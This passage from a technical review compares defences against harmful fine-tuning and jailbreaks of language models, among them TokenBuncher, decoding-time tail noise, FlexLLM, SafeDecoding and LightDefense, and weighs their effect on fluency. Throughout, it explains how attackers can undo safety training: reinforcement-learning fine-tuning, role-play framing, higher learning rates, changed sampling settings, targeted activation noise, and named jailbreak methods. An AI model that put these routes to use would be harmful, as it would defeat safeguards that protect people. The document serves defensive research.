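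Attacks that changed the style of the questions worked better. Feng and colleagues attacked with three groups of requests from another dataset, SORRY-Bench. Plainly worded requests and requests full of slang and misspellings both left the Harmful Score under 2%. Requests wrapped in role-play or invented scenarios raised it to 13.50% on HarmBench and 14.06% on StrongREJECT. Those scores are far below the undefended model's scores after an attack but about twice its scores before one. The Judge Score on HarmBench reached 5.32, so more than half the answers must have been of some use.

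They fixed this by adding 10% of the role-play requests to the defender's data and training for another 100 steps, after which the scores fell to 0.50% and zero. The method can therefore cover a style of request once the defender has examples of it, but this result is little evidence that it would cover the next unfamiliar style. A developer also cannot apply the fix to weights it has already released. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of the defender's data limits the defence.

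The reasoning model in the tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was less safe than the other models before the attack. Without the defence, its Harmful Scores were 24.75% on HarmBench and 37.38% on StrongREJECT, and the attack raised them to 46.00% and 69.97%. With TokenBuncher, both scores were about 12% before and after the attack. The defence therefore stopped the attack from making the model more harmful, but roughly one answer in eight was harmful from the start. Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that a chain of thought has many more places where the choice of token can go wrong, and the training did not make all of them predictable.

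An attacker can also start with supervised fine-tuning and then switch to reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues tried up to 2,000 supervised steps followed by 100 steps of Harmful-RL. This could restore harmfulness, but the model's maths scores fell, and they fell further when the researchers added part of SEAM to the defence. They compared the result with an undefended model that went through reinforcement learning alone. Supervised fine-tuning also damages undefended models, as seen in the fall to 33.2% on GSM8K, so TokenBuncher may not have caused all of the loss. Putting an undefended model through both stages would show how much of it came from TokenBuncher.

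They did not test an attack with a higher learning rate, although the learning rate is one of the easiest things for an attacker to change. Part of their theoretical case is that low entropy makes the gradient, and therefore the learning signal, very small. An attacker can compensate by raising the learning rate. The optimiser they used, AdamW, already compensates to some extent because it rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

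The attacker could also improve the reward model. Feng and colleagues noticed that attacked models sometimes learned to earn high rewards with answers that people would not consider dangerous. They point out that fixing this would make Harmful-RL stronger.

### How the answers were sampled

During the attacks, the model sampled from its whole vocabulary. To measure harmfulness afterwards, Feng and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 50, which excludes most low-probability tokens. These settings are ordinary, but they matter here because the defence adds randomness to those tokens.

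If the defended model has learned its target exactly, it puts 99% of the probability on the refusal token and 1% on noise. Top-p sampling at 0.95 then keeps only the refusal token, so no noise can appear in the test. In the attacker's untruncated rollouts, a 100-token refusal would have a 63% chance of containing at least one noise token, though the real chance is probably lower because the entropy training keeps pushing the tail down. A clean refusal in the test is therefore weak evidence about what the tail contains. After an attack, nonsense can appear only if its tokens have risen into the top 50 and the top 95% of the probability, so the garbled replies in the paper must come from noise that the attack raised into that range.

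The same settings could hide harmful tokens that remain in the tail. Changing the settings is enough to jailbreak some models, but Feng and colleagues report harmfulness under only one combination of settings.

They used greedy decoding for GSM8K and MATH, so the lower maths scores can't come from the model occasionally sampling a noise token. The attack must have changed which token the model ranks first, on harmless questions as well as harmful ones. This supports their claim that attacking the model damages it more widely, but it also means the damage is a change in the weights, which further training might repair. They did not test whether an attacker could restore the lost ability by training the model on some ordinary maths data afterwards.

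### No outside replication

No other group seems to have published a replication of these results or used TokenBuncher as a baseline. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on another defence against harmful fine-tuning, cites TokenBuncher in a list of related work. The two large independent tests of such defences don't include it and mainly cover other kinds of attack.

The results from Hossain and colleagues are a reason for caution about any defence that only its designers have tested. The team ran nine attacks on 21 open models, five of which had extra defences, and tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They scored answers from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT judge. On every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while staying within the 10% limit on lost ability. TokenBuncher has not been tested against an attacker who tries this many settings and keeps the best.

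In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a supervised attack continues. They applied six defences, including Booster and CTRAP, to four models and fine-tuned each one on 9,000 harmful answers for three passes, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than at release. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with StrongREJECT scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, though that model was less capable from the start.

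TokenBuncher's results stayed flat over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, while most of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested had weakened before the end of the first pass. The comparison favours TokenBuncher, but Zloczower and colleagues attacked with supervised fine-tuning. An attacker with the weights could also choose that method, and Feng and colleagues concede that it can recover some harmful behaviour even with TokenBuncher.

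## What happens when the probabilities are altered during decoding itself?

The Token Noiser alters the tail before an attack starts. Noise during decoding would come later, after the attacker's prompt has shaped the probabilities. For models that generate text from left to right, nobody seems to have published a defence that adds noise to the tail logits at each step. RESTA, from Hase and colleagues, acts during generation but adds its noise to the prompt's embeddings. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) proposes a related defence that randomly changes the sampling settings from one request to the next. The effects of adding tail noise during decoding therefore have to be calculated, and no experiment has checked the calculations.

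### Three ways to scramble the tail

The toy model from earlier opens its reply with "I", "Sorry" or "As" 99.3% of the time, which leaves 0.7% for "Sure", "Here" and "Lamp". If the decoder treats those last three tokens as the tail, it could scramble them in at least three ways:

- Gaussian noise adds a random number to each tail logit, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
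- Reshuffling keeps the same set of tail probabilities but deals them out to the tail tokens at random.
- Flattening gives every tail token the same probability, which is the tail's total divided by the number of tokens in it.

Gaussian noise looks neutral because it raises logits as often as it lowers them. But softmax takes the exponential of each logit, so adding σz to a logit multiplies the token's weight by exp(σz). With σ = 2, a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the weight by 7.4 and an equal fall divides it by 7.4. The average of those two outcomes is 3.8, not 1. Averaging over the whole bell curve gives

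E[exp(σz)] = ∫ exp(σz) · exp(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = exp(σ²/2)

The last step works because σz − z²/2 equals σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2, and the second term gives another bell curve, which integrates to one. If the tail is small, the noise hardly changes the total weight of all the tokens, so the tail's expected probability also grows by a factor of about exp(σ²/2), which is 7.4 at σ = 2.

| σ | Average multiplier | Tail's share, starting from 0.7% | Chance that "Lamp" overtakes "Sure" |
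|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 2.1% | 17% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 5.0% | 24% |

The third column assumes that thousands of tokens share the tail, so their random changes average out. When a few tokens hold most of the tail's probability, the tail grows less. At σ = 2, the probability of "Sure" in the toy model rises fivefold, from 0.47% to about 2.4%, because even the largest random increases can't push it above 100%.

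Gaussian noise can therefore make the model more likely to depart from a refusal, and it scrambles the low-probability tokens poorly. Even at σ = 2, "Sure" still ranks above "Lamp" three times out of four.

A developer could cancel the growth by subtracting σ²/2 from every tail logit, but this would also cancel most of the noise's effect. Over many replies, how often a token is sampled depends on its average probability, and the correction makes that average nearly the same as it was without noise, for both "Sure" and "Lamp". Because the noise is independent across steps, the same holds for whole replies.

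Reshuffling the tail probabilities afresh at every step gives each tail token an equal share on average, as in the Token Noiser's training target. Under plain sampling, this produces exactly the same distribution of texts as flattening. In a vocabulary with 50,000 tail tokens, either method would cut the chance of opening with "Sure" from about 1 in 210 to about 1 in 7 million. The total probability of leaving the refusal stays at 0.7%, and nearly all of it goes to nonsense.

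So flattening achieves the proposal's aim at this step without randomness. Randomness would add a benefit only if the provider reused the same noise, for example by computing it from a secret key and the preceding text, so that a second attempt at the same point would face the same scrambled order of tokens.

### Noise that arrives after the attack

These calculations assume the model is about to refuse. A successful jailbreak changes the logits before the decoder adds noise, so the decoder identifies the tail from the changed probabilities.

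The refusal can then end up in the tail, and none of the three designs stops the attack. As in the earlier example with "Sure" at 84%, reshuffling or flattening leaves the compliant opening's probability unchanged and turns most of the remaining refusals into nonsense. Gaussian noise at σ = 2 would instead raise the refusal's share, for example from 0.5% to at most about 4%. This noise favors whichever response is less likely, so it makes a refusing model refuse less often and a jailbroken model refuse slightly more often.

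Noise added during decoding also comes too late against an attacker who fine-tunes a hosted model, as the Booster example showed. Feng and colleagues' Token Noiser changes the weights before such an attack begins.

Noise added during decoding can still help against attacks that act on the probabilities after the noise is added. For instance, an interface might let customers ban chosen tokens, and an attacker could ban "I", "Sorry" and "As" because refusals often begin with them. If the provider shuffled the probabilities of the unlikely tokens before applying the ban, the attacker would get mostly nonsense, though it would be simpler to stop customers from banning those words. Noise can also help against an attacker who doesn't alter the model but samples replies until one departs from the refusal by chance.

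### Before or after truncation

Most decoders also truncate the distribution by discarding low-probability tokens. If they do this before the noise is added, there may be no low-probability tokens left to randomize. In the toy model, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only "I" and "Sorry", so neither "Sure" nor "Lamp" can appear. A provider that controls the decoding can therefore achieve the purpose of the noise through truncation alone, without producing nonsense.

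If the noise is added before top-p filtering, the outcome depends on how the noise is designed. Reshuffling or flattening the tail leaves its total probability at 0.7%, so top-p at 0.95 keeps "I" and "Sorry" and discards all the scrambled tokens.

Top-k behaves differently. According to Chen and colleagues, models loaded from Hugging Face, a widely used library and repository, use k = 50 by default. If the head contains three tokens, the other 47 places go to the highest-ranked tokens in the tail. These are likely to include "Sure" without noise, but are mostly senseless after a reshuffle. Live scrambling would add protection here, because top-k alone can leave compliant openings available to an attacker. Switching to top-p would also work at this step.

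Gaussian noise works less well with truncation, because it can lift a tail token into the set that truncation keeps. At σ = 2, top-p at 0.95 would keep "Sure" in about one draw in six, and the toy model would open about 2% of its replies with it, compared with none without the noise. Even under greedy decoding, the model would open about one reply in 160 with "Sure", because the noise occasionally lifts it above "I".

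All of this assumes that the provider runs the decoder. Anyone who holds the weights can leave the step out.

### Random sampling settings

FlexLLM is a moving target defence, which keeps changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Chen and colleagues designed it for developers who rent a model through an interface. These developers cannot see the logits, but they can choose the sampling settings and the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request.

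Before deployment, the method tries all 3,990 combinations of 19 temperatures, seven values of top-p, six of top-k and five limits on reply length. It runs harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, under each combination and records which replies contain "I'm sorry". It then gives each combination a weight, adds similar combinations by making small random changes, and draws one at random for each incoming request. It also rotates system prompts. ChatGPT rewords the original prompt, changing up to ten words, and the method keeps the versions that best withstand attacks.

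This changes how much of the tail can be sampled and how heavily each token is weighted, but sensible tail tokens remain more likely than senseless ones. The randomness is also introduced once per request rather than at every token.

Chen and colleagues tested five models of about 7 billion parameters against four attacks. GCG appends an optimised string of odd characters to the request. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts by mutating and recombining them, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite them, and DeepInception wraps the request in nested fiction. On Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, the average attack success rate was 33% without a defence and 15% with FlexLLM. The average fell from 9% to 3% on Vicuna and from 3% to 1% on Llama 2. The attacks never succeeded on the other two models, even without a defence.

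An ablation comes closer to testing randomness itself by comparing the full method with one fixed sampling setting and with settings that change at random on every run. The averages over the four attacks are below.

| Model | Fixed setting | Random settings | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Guanaco | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
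| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

On four of the five models, random switching did about as well as keeping one setting, so most of the full method's benefit must come from something else, such as the choice of settings or the system prompts. Chen and colleagues report running time and text quality separately for the sampling and prompt parts, but they do not break down attack success this way.

Several details make the results hard to trust. The published algorithm gives each combination a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of refusals it produced, so it favours the settings that produced the fewest refusals. A defence needs the opposite, although the published algorithm may not match what the team ran. The paper's headline claim is that attack success fell from 74% to 0%, but the 74% was measured with a different defence, which seems to have made Dolphin more vulnerable. The same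 attack succeeded only 10% of the time against the undefended model. Two of the paper's tables also list the same four FlexLLM scores on Dolphin but assign them to different attacks.

The baselines also look wrong. Chen and colleagues reused attack prompts from Xu and colleagues, who found that these four attacks succeeded on undefended Vicuna 88% to 100% of the time. In the FlexLLM tests, the same attacks succeeded 0% to 18% of the time. Xu and colleagues' defence had no effect in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and attack in these tests, which suggests that it was not working properly.

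A sounder idea in the paper is to stop the attacker from choosing the sampling settings. On undefended Dolphin, attacks succeeded 20% of the time on average under ordinary settings and 33% when the attacker could pick the most favourable ones. With FlexLLM, the success rate was the same in both cases. But a provider would also prevent this advantage by choosing one good setting and refusing to change it.

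### Noise inside the model

Experiments also show that adding noise elsewhere in the model can weaken refusals. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations, or internal representations, at every layer, with fresh noise at each pass. They gave the models plainly harmful requests that models usually refuse, without a jailbreak, and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label each reply safe or unsafe. They repeated this 12 times at each noise level.

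| Model | Unsafe replies without noise | Highest average with noise | σ at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1% | 31% | 0.0095 |
| Gemma (2B) | 5% | 31% | 0.20 |
| Gemma (7B) | 6% | 26% | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2 (7B) | 12% | 26% | 0.00325 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 2% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Yi 1.5 (6B) | 30% | 35% | 0.009 |

Noise tolerance varied by a factor of more than 100 between models, so a developer could not reuse one model's setting on another. Harm did not always increase with noise, since Qwen 2 peaked at 26% and fell to 19% at the next noise level.

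Shahani and Scheutz warn that Llama Guard 2 may count incoherent text as harmful. They kept the noise low enough that the models still wrote readable text, and they checked replies by hand, so incoherent text is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Their explanation is that safety training makes small changes to a model, which noise disrupts before it damages older abilities. The evidence that those abilities last longer is weaker. They tested reasoning on a version of Llama 3.1 (8B) that DeepSeek had trained to reason, using 15 problems from a mathematics competition. It solved four without noise and an average of 3.8 at σ = 0.006, but only 0.8 at σ = 0.008. The ordinary Llama 3.1 gave unsafe replies only 9% of the time at σ = 0.008. If the two models are equally sensitive, the noise ruined most of the reasoning before it did the most damage to refusals.

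Unlike tail noise, activation noise disturbs every logit, including those of high-probability tokens, and its effects build up from layer to layer. A decoder that changed only the tail would be gentler, and the figures in the table can't be used to predict how much harm it would cause. The figures do show that noise with no direction can take a model from a refusal to a readable harmful answer, which is also the danger in the Gaussian calculation.

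Qwen 2.5 (7B) was an exception. As the noise increased, it went from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no text, with no harmful stage in between. Tail scrambling is meant to produce this behaviour. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that the reason is Qwen 2.5's reinforcement learning, which included a reward for harmlessness. They did not test this, and Qwen 2.5 also has a different architecture from Qwen 2 and more than twice as much training data.

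An attacker with access to a model's internals can also choose where to add noise. Promptfoo's *Targeted Noise Injection Jailbreak*, an entry in a vulnerability catalogue, describes an attack called XBreaking that adds Gaussian noise at or before the layers most responsible for filtering content. The entry lists seven open models on which the attack's inventors tried it.

Defenders can select noise too. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* reports that it was always possible to find noise that made a jailbroken model refuse again, whatever the jailbreak method. Disturbing the last token of the prompt worked better than disturbing its three most harmful words or randomly selected tokens. The method searches for noise that restores refusals, so randomly drawn noise may not have the same effect.

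### Changes with a direction

Some decoding defences drop randomness and push the probabilities towards a refusal. SafeDecoding, from Xu and colleagues, does this with a second model. They collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, had the original model answer them, and used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that properly refused. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on these refusals produced what they call the expert. When a request comes in, both models predict the next token, and the decoder considers only tokens that rank highly in both lists, with a minimum of five candidates. It scores each of them as

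P(x) = p(x) + α · (p′(x) − p(x))

where p is the original model's probability and p′ is the expert's. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which makes the score 3p′(x) − 2p(x). A token therefore gets a positive score only if the expert gives it more than two thirds of the probability that the original model does. If a jailbreak raises "Sure" to 84% in the original model and the expert gives it 5%, the score is negative and the decoder will not choose it. The method applies this rule to the first two tokens and then lets the original model continue alone.

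LightDefense, which Yang, Peng and colleagues introduced in *LightDefense* (2025), needs no second model. It uses 26 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and an unsafe reply. From these it works out how common each token is at the start of refusals (P⁺) and at the start of unsafe replies (P⁻). It then adjusts the first three tokens of a new reply so that

new p(x) ∝ p(x) · (P⁺(x) / P⁻(x))^α

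In one of the paper's examples, α is about 5.5. At that strength, a token that is twice as common in refusals as in unsafe replies has its weight multiplied by about 45, and a token with the opposite pattern has it divided by 45. Gaussian noise multiplies both by the same factor on average. (The paper also gives a version that adds the differences between P⁺ and P⁻ before a softmax. It calls the two versions equivalent, but they are not.)

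The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna. SAP30 is a set of automatically generated attack prompts.

| Attack | No defence | SafeDecoding | LightDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 9% | 2% |

The first two columns of results are the same in both papers, so Yang and colleagues probably copied them rather than repeating the SafeDecoding experiment. Their own tests cover only the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2.

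Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. By this measure, a defence that answered every jailbreak with gibberish would have a 100% attack success rate, so anyone comparing tail noise with SafeDecoding would need a different measure. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each reply from 1 to 5. SafeDecoding lowered the average for GCG attacks from 4.7 to 1.12.

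### Where directed methods fail

SafeDecoding's main weakness is that it alters only the first few tokens, so the model can begin by refusing and then comply anyway. This happened in 31 of 250 responses, or 12%, though Xu and colleagues call such cases rare. The defence also weakens under top-p sampling, with more attacks succeeding as p increases, because the decoder can still draw harmful tokens that SafeDecoding has made less likely. Cutting off the tail of low-probability tokens therefore helps the defence in this case.

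*Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (2024) tries to avoid late compliance by adjusting the logits at every step. It feeds the text written so far back into the model to get a second set of logits, which reflect the model's assessment of that text, and combines them with the original logits. This needs no separate expert, but the model must be able to recognise harm in its own output, and the second set of logits adds computation at each token.

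SafeDecoding's effect on ordinary users is less clear. Xu and colleagues measured almost no loss for Vicuna on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, where the score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. *SafeInt* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports a larger drop, from 5.21 to 4.84. The scores without the defence also differ, so the two teams evidently ran the test differently.

LightDefense reduces this drawback by estimating whether a request is harmful before intervening. It rewords the prompt several times and compares the model's answers. If they agree closely, the method treats the model as certain and the request as probably harmful. Yang and colleagues justify this with a correlation of −0.86 between uncertainty and harmfulness in their data. The defence switches off when uncertainty exceeds 0.6 on their scale.

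Much of the method's usefulness depends on this switch. On XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, LightDefense cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 92% to 4%, and the model still answered 96.2% of the harmless prompts. When Yang and colleagues applied the same strength to every request, the attack success rate fell to 2%, but the model answered only 62.2% of the harmless prompts.

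The link between certainty and harm may not hold for every attack. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 1,000 harmless and attacked sentences and found that the first token of the reply had higher entropy when the sentence contained an attack. Both findings could be correct, because entropy at one position and disagreement between several answers are different measures. But LightDefense would misclassify a jailbreak as harmless if it made the model's answers vary.

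The choice of reference prompts also matters. When all 26 came from a single category, such as illegal activity, the attack success rate on XSTest rose from 4% to 10%. Yang and colleagues report a slowdown of only 1%, but they measured the average time per generated token, which may not include the time spent generating the extra answers that the uncertainty estimate requires.

The main advantage of adding noise to low-probability tokens during decoding is that it needs no expert model or list of harmful prompts. But the noise would also affect ordinary replies, so a provider that wants to avoid this needs the same kind of switch as LightDefense. If the provider can already tell that a request is harmful, returning a refusal is safer than letting the model continue with the noise added.

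*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) criticises SafeDecoding for requiring access to the model's internals and staying fixed after deployment. The company that runs a model has this access, but a developer who rents the model does not and so cannot use SafeDecoding. Live tail noise has the same limitation, since a customer cannot change logits on someone else's server.

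Randomness might address the criticism that SafeDecoding stays fixed. Xu and colleagues plan to investigate versions that choose α and the number of protected tokens at random, so that an attacker cannot tune a prompt to one known configuration. These versions would vary how strongly and for how many tokens they push the model, but they would always push it towards a refusal. The FlexLLM ablation gives little reason to expect much from random switching alone, although the settings it varied did not push towards refusal.

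## What does the noise cost in fluency and usefulness?

Adding noise to low-probability tokens harms an ordinary answer only when the decoder samples one of them. The amount of harm depends on how often that happens and how well the model recovers afterwards.

### One odd token becomes context

A language model predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own mistakes. If it writes "lamp" in the middle of a sentence about tax, it has to continue the sentence with that word in it.

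Holtzman and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Under GPT-2 Large, human text had a perplexity of 12.4 and the model's own plain samples had a perplexity of 22.7, so a typical token in the samples was about half as likely as one in the human text. Sampling with top-p at 0.95 lowered the perplexity to 13.1. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that unlikely tokens create contexts from which the model has difficulty returning to normal text. Perplexity alone can't prove this, because samples from a model that gave too much probability to rare words at every step would also have high perplexity.

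Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offer a simple picture of where the bad tokens come from. They treat the model's distribution as a mixture:

p(i) = λ · p\*(i) + (1 − λ) · q(i)

Here p\* is the true distribution of human text, q is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Training produces the q term because the loss, −ln p, becomes infinite if a word appears that the model gave zero probability, so it is safer for the model to give every word a little. Truncation works by removing q. The Token Noiser's target has the same form, with the refusal token in place of p\* and 1% of random noise in place of q, so by design it adds what truncation is meant to remove.

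Hewitt and colleagues used a 5-gram model to show how much damage q can do. Such a model predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. Its samples are locally coherent, but mixing in a uniform distribution turned the text to nonsense as soon as the model drew a word that its counts did not allow. That word created a sequence absent from the training text, so the next word could come only from the uniform distribution and was random too.

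Neural models can do better, because they generalise to sequences absent from their training data and may treat a stray word as a typing error. Hewitt and colleagues report MAUVE scores for samples of up to 1,024 words. MAUVE measures how closely generated text matches human text in quality and variety, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| GPT-2 version | Plain sampling | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 0.589 | 0.874 |
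| 355 million | 0.373 | 0.917 |
| 774 million | 0.845 | 0.932 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.882 | 0.944 |

The gap is much narrower for the two larger models. Either their tails contain fewer bad tokens or they recover better from them, and a current model would probably lose even less. But scrambling would remove any advantage from a better tail, because it fills the tail with random words regardless of how good it was.

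### How the errors add up

Call a token junk if it makes no sense where it appears, and let e be the chance that any one step produces junk. If e is the same at every step, an answer of T tokens contains no junk with probability

(1 − e)^T

| Chance of junk per step (e) | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 14% |
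| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.001% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

An error rate that is harmless in a one-line reply can spoil nearly every long one. To keep 99% of 2,000-token answers free of junk tokens, the per-token error rate e has to be about 0.0005%, or one in 200,000.

In reality, e varies from step to step. It is tiny when the next word is obvious and larger when many words would do. One junk token also tends to lead to more, because the model then spreads its probability more widely. This makes spoiled answers worse but doesn't change the chance of a completely clean one. In the worst case, where one junk token ruins everything after it, a 500-token answer would be readable for 79% of its length on average at e = 0.1%, and for only 20% at e = 1%.

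Some loss of fluency occurs even without added noise, since plain sampling already draws from the tail. Suppose the tail holds 0.7% of the probability, as in the toy model, and half of that belongs to words that would fit. Then e is 0.35%, and about half of all 200-token answers are clean. Reshuffling the tail leaves its total at 0.7% but makes nearly every draw from it junk, so only about a quarter of these answers are clean. Gaussian noise with σ = 2 is far worse because it also enlarges the tail to about 5%. Only 36% of 20-token answers would then be clean, and almost no 200-token answers would be.

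Applying top-p after the reshuffle would avoid most of this cost, because it discards nearly all the scrambled tokens.

### Which tokens count as the tail?

A scheme that adds noise during decoding needs a cutoff for the tail at every step, and a bad cutoff can raise e greatly. Hewitt and colleagues found that top-p often puts the cutoff in the wrong place. After the words "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%, so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other token, including good ones such as "was" and "'s". If a developer shuffled everything outside the top-p set and sampled without truncation, 4% of draws at this step would be nonsense.

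A fixed cut-off fails in the opposite situation. After "The", top-p with GPT-2 keeps more than ten thousand words, most of which must have tiny probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues' own method, η-sampling, therefore lowers the cut-off when the distribution is spread out. It discards a token if its probability is below

η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−H))

where H is the entropy and ε is about 0.0009. If ten thousand words were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.01%. A fixed cut-off at 0.09% would discard all of them, whereas η falls to 0.0003% and keeps them. People who compared the endings of long documents preferred η-sampling to top-p in 53% of cases and top-p in 40%.

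Moderately unlikely words also help a model stop repeating itself. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large openings of Wikipedia biographies with the last three tokens repeated five extra times. With top-p, 47% of the continuations kept repeating, compared with 26% for η-sampling. The tokens that would sensibly end such a loop are among the less likely ones, so if a scheme shuffled them, the model would be left with mostly nonsensical ways to end it.

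Adding noise only to tokens with probabilities below η would do the least harm to ordinary text, but in the toy model it would miss the compliant openings that the noise is supposed to destroy. The refusal is so likely that the entropy is low, and η equals 0.09%. "Sure" has a probability of 0.47% and "Here" has 0.17%, so both are above the cut-off and the noise would affect only "Lamp".

Theory also suggests that not all low-probability tokens are junk. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) prove that discarding every token below some threshold can guarantee that the remaining tokens are all possible in real text, but some of the discarded tokens may be possible too. They can also prove without a threshold that certain tokens are possible, using a known limit on which distributions a softmax layer can express.

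Another option is to exclude the original model's low-probability tokens and alter only the likely ones. In *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first apply top-p, then lower the probability of any remaining token that is likely under a copy of the model tuned on toxic comments. With GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 11.5%, while perplexity rose by 8%, from 25.5 to 27.5.

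Even this careful method reduces fluency more as it gets stronger. In a separate validation run, Niu and colleagues raised the strength setting from 5 to 9, which increased perplexity from 26.7 to 29.6 but reduced the toxic share only from 11.5% to 10.8%. Their method changes probabilities in a useful direction and among plausible words. Random changes that alter the text have neither advantage, so they would need to alter it very rarely to reduce fluency as little.

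### Code, arithmetic and tool calls

Prose is redundant, so a reader who finds one strange adjective in a paragraph can usually work out what it should have been.

Code tolerates far fewer errors than prose. In a 500-token program, one stray token in a variable name or one missing bracket can stop the whole program from running. In arithmetic, later lines depend on earlier results, so one wrong digit can carry through to the answer. A tool call is a request that a model writes for another program to carry out, such as searching a database or deleting a file. If a stray token breaks the request's format, the other program will probably reject it. If the stray token is inside a file name or an amount of money, the format may still be valid, and the program may carry out the wrong action.

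Agents, models that carry out tasks by making many such calls, also write a lot of tokens. Fifty calls of 40 tokens each come to 2,000 tokens, so at e = 0.01% nearly one task in five would contain a junk token in a call. At the same rate, only 14% of 20,000-token chains of thought would contain no junk tokens.

The problem is smaller than this suggests, for two reasons. The next token in code or arithmetic is often almost certain, so the tail holds less probability. Scrambling can also make errors easier to spot. In a sum, a token drawn from an unshuffled tail may be a plausible wrong digit that nobody notices, while one drawn from a shuffled tail is more likely to be a word that clearly doesn't belong. A compiler or a test can catch that kind of error and the model can try again, though the extra attempt takes more time and compute.

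### Adding noise only to harmful requests

The obvious way to protect ordinary users is gating, or applying the noise only when a request seems harmful. How well this works depends on how accurately harmful requests are identified.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, and the 10 harmful requests it misses get no noise. About 92% of the requests that get noise are therefore harmless. The model is not inclined to refuse these, so most get a normal answer with occasional junk in it. If the answers are 500 tokens long and e is 0.1%, about 390 of the 999 contain at least one junk token.

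A false alarm of this kind can be worse than an unnecessary refusal, because the user may not notice that the answer is slightly corrupted. After a refusal, they know the request failed and can rephrase it.

In TokenBuncher, Feng and colleagues restrict the noise loss to harmful questions during training, rather than running a detector while the model is in use. On harmful questions, they alternate between rewarding low entropy and applying the noise loss. On harmless questions, they reward the model for keeping its probabilities close to the original ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They used 800 harmless questions from AlpacaEval and 10,000 harmful ones.

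People who download the weights can't simply switch off this gate or the noise, but the developer can't easily adjust the gate either. If the model has learned to treat chemistry homework as dangerous, correcting it takes more training, whereas a provider can change a detector's threshold in a minute. When the gate makes this mistake, the user should mostly see a refusal rather than a garbled answer, because the training makes the refusal overwhelmingly likely.

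### TokenBuncher on harmless tasks

Feng and colleagues tested the defended models on harmless tasks before any attack. The table gives percentages without and with TokenBuncher. The last column is the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | XSTest, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.0 → 82.8 | 65.4 → 62.8 | 44.87 → 43.25 | 90.8 → 88.4 |
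| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 → 87.6 | 70.4 → 72.8 | 57.24 → 56.11 | 98.4 → 96.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 52.0 → 53.0 | 42.55 → 43.75 | 96.8 → 93.6 |

Across the first three tests, the scores fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or 0.3% in relative terms. Some individual changes may be chance. On the maths tests, which had 500 problems each, the 7B model solved nine fewer on GSM8K and twelve more on MATH. Two independent runs of that size could easily differ by two or three points with no real change in ability. The other defences did much more damage. On the same model, RepNoise reduced GSM8K accuracy to 77.0% and SEAM reduced it to 36.4%.

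Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the defended 3B model on number puzzles and on GSM8K, and its accuracy rose about as fast as the original model's.

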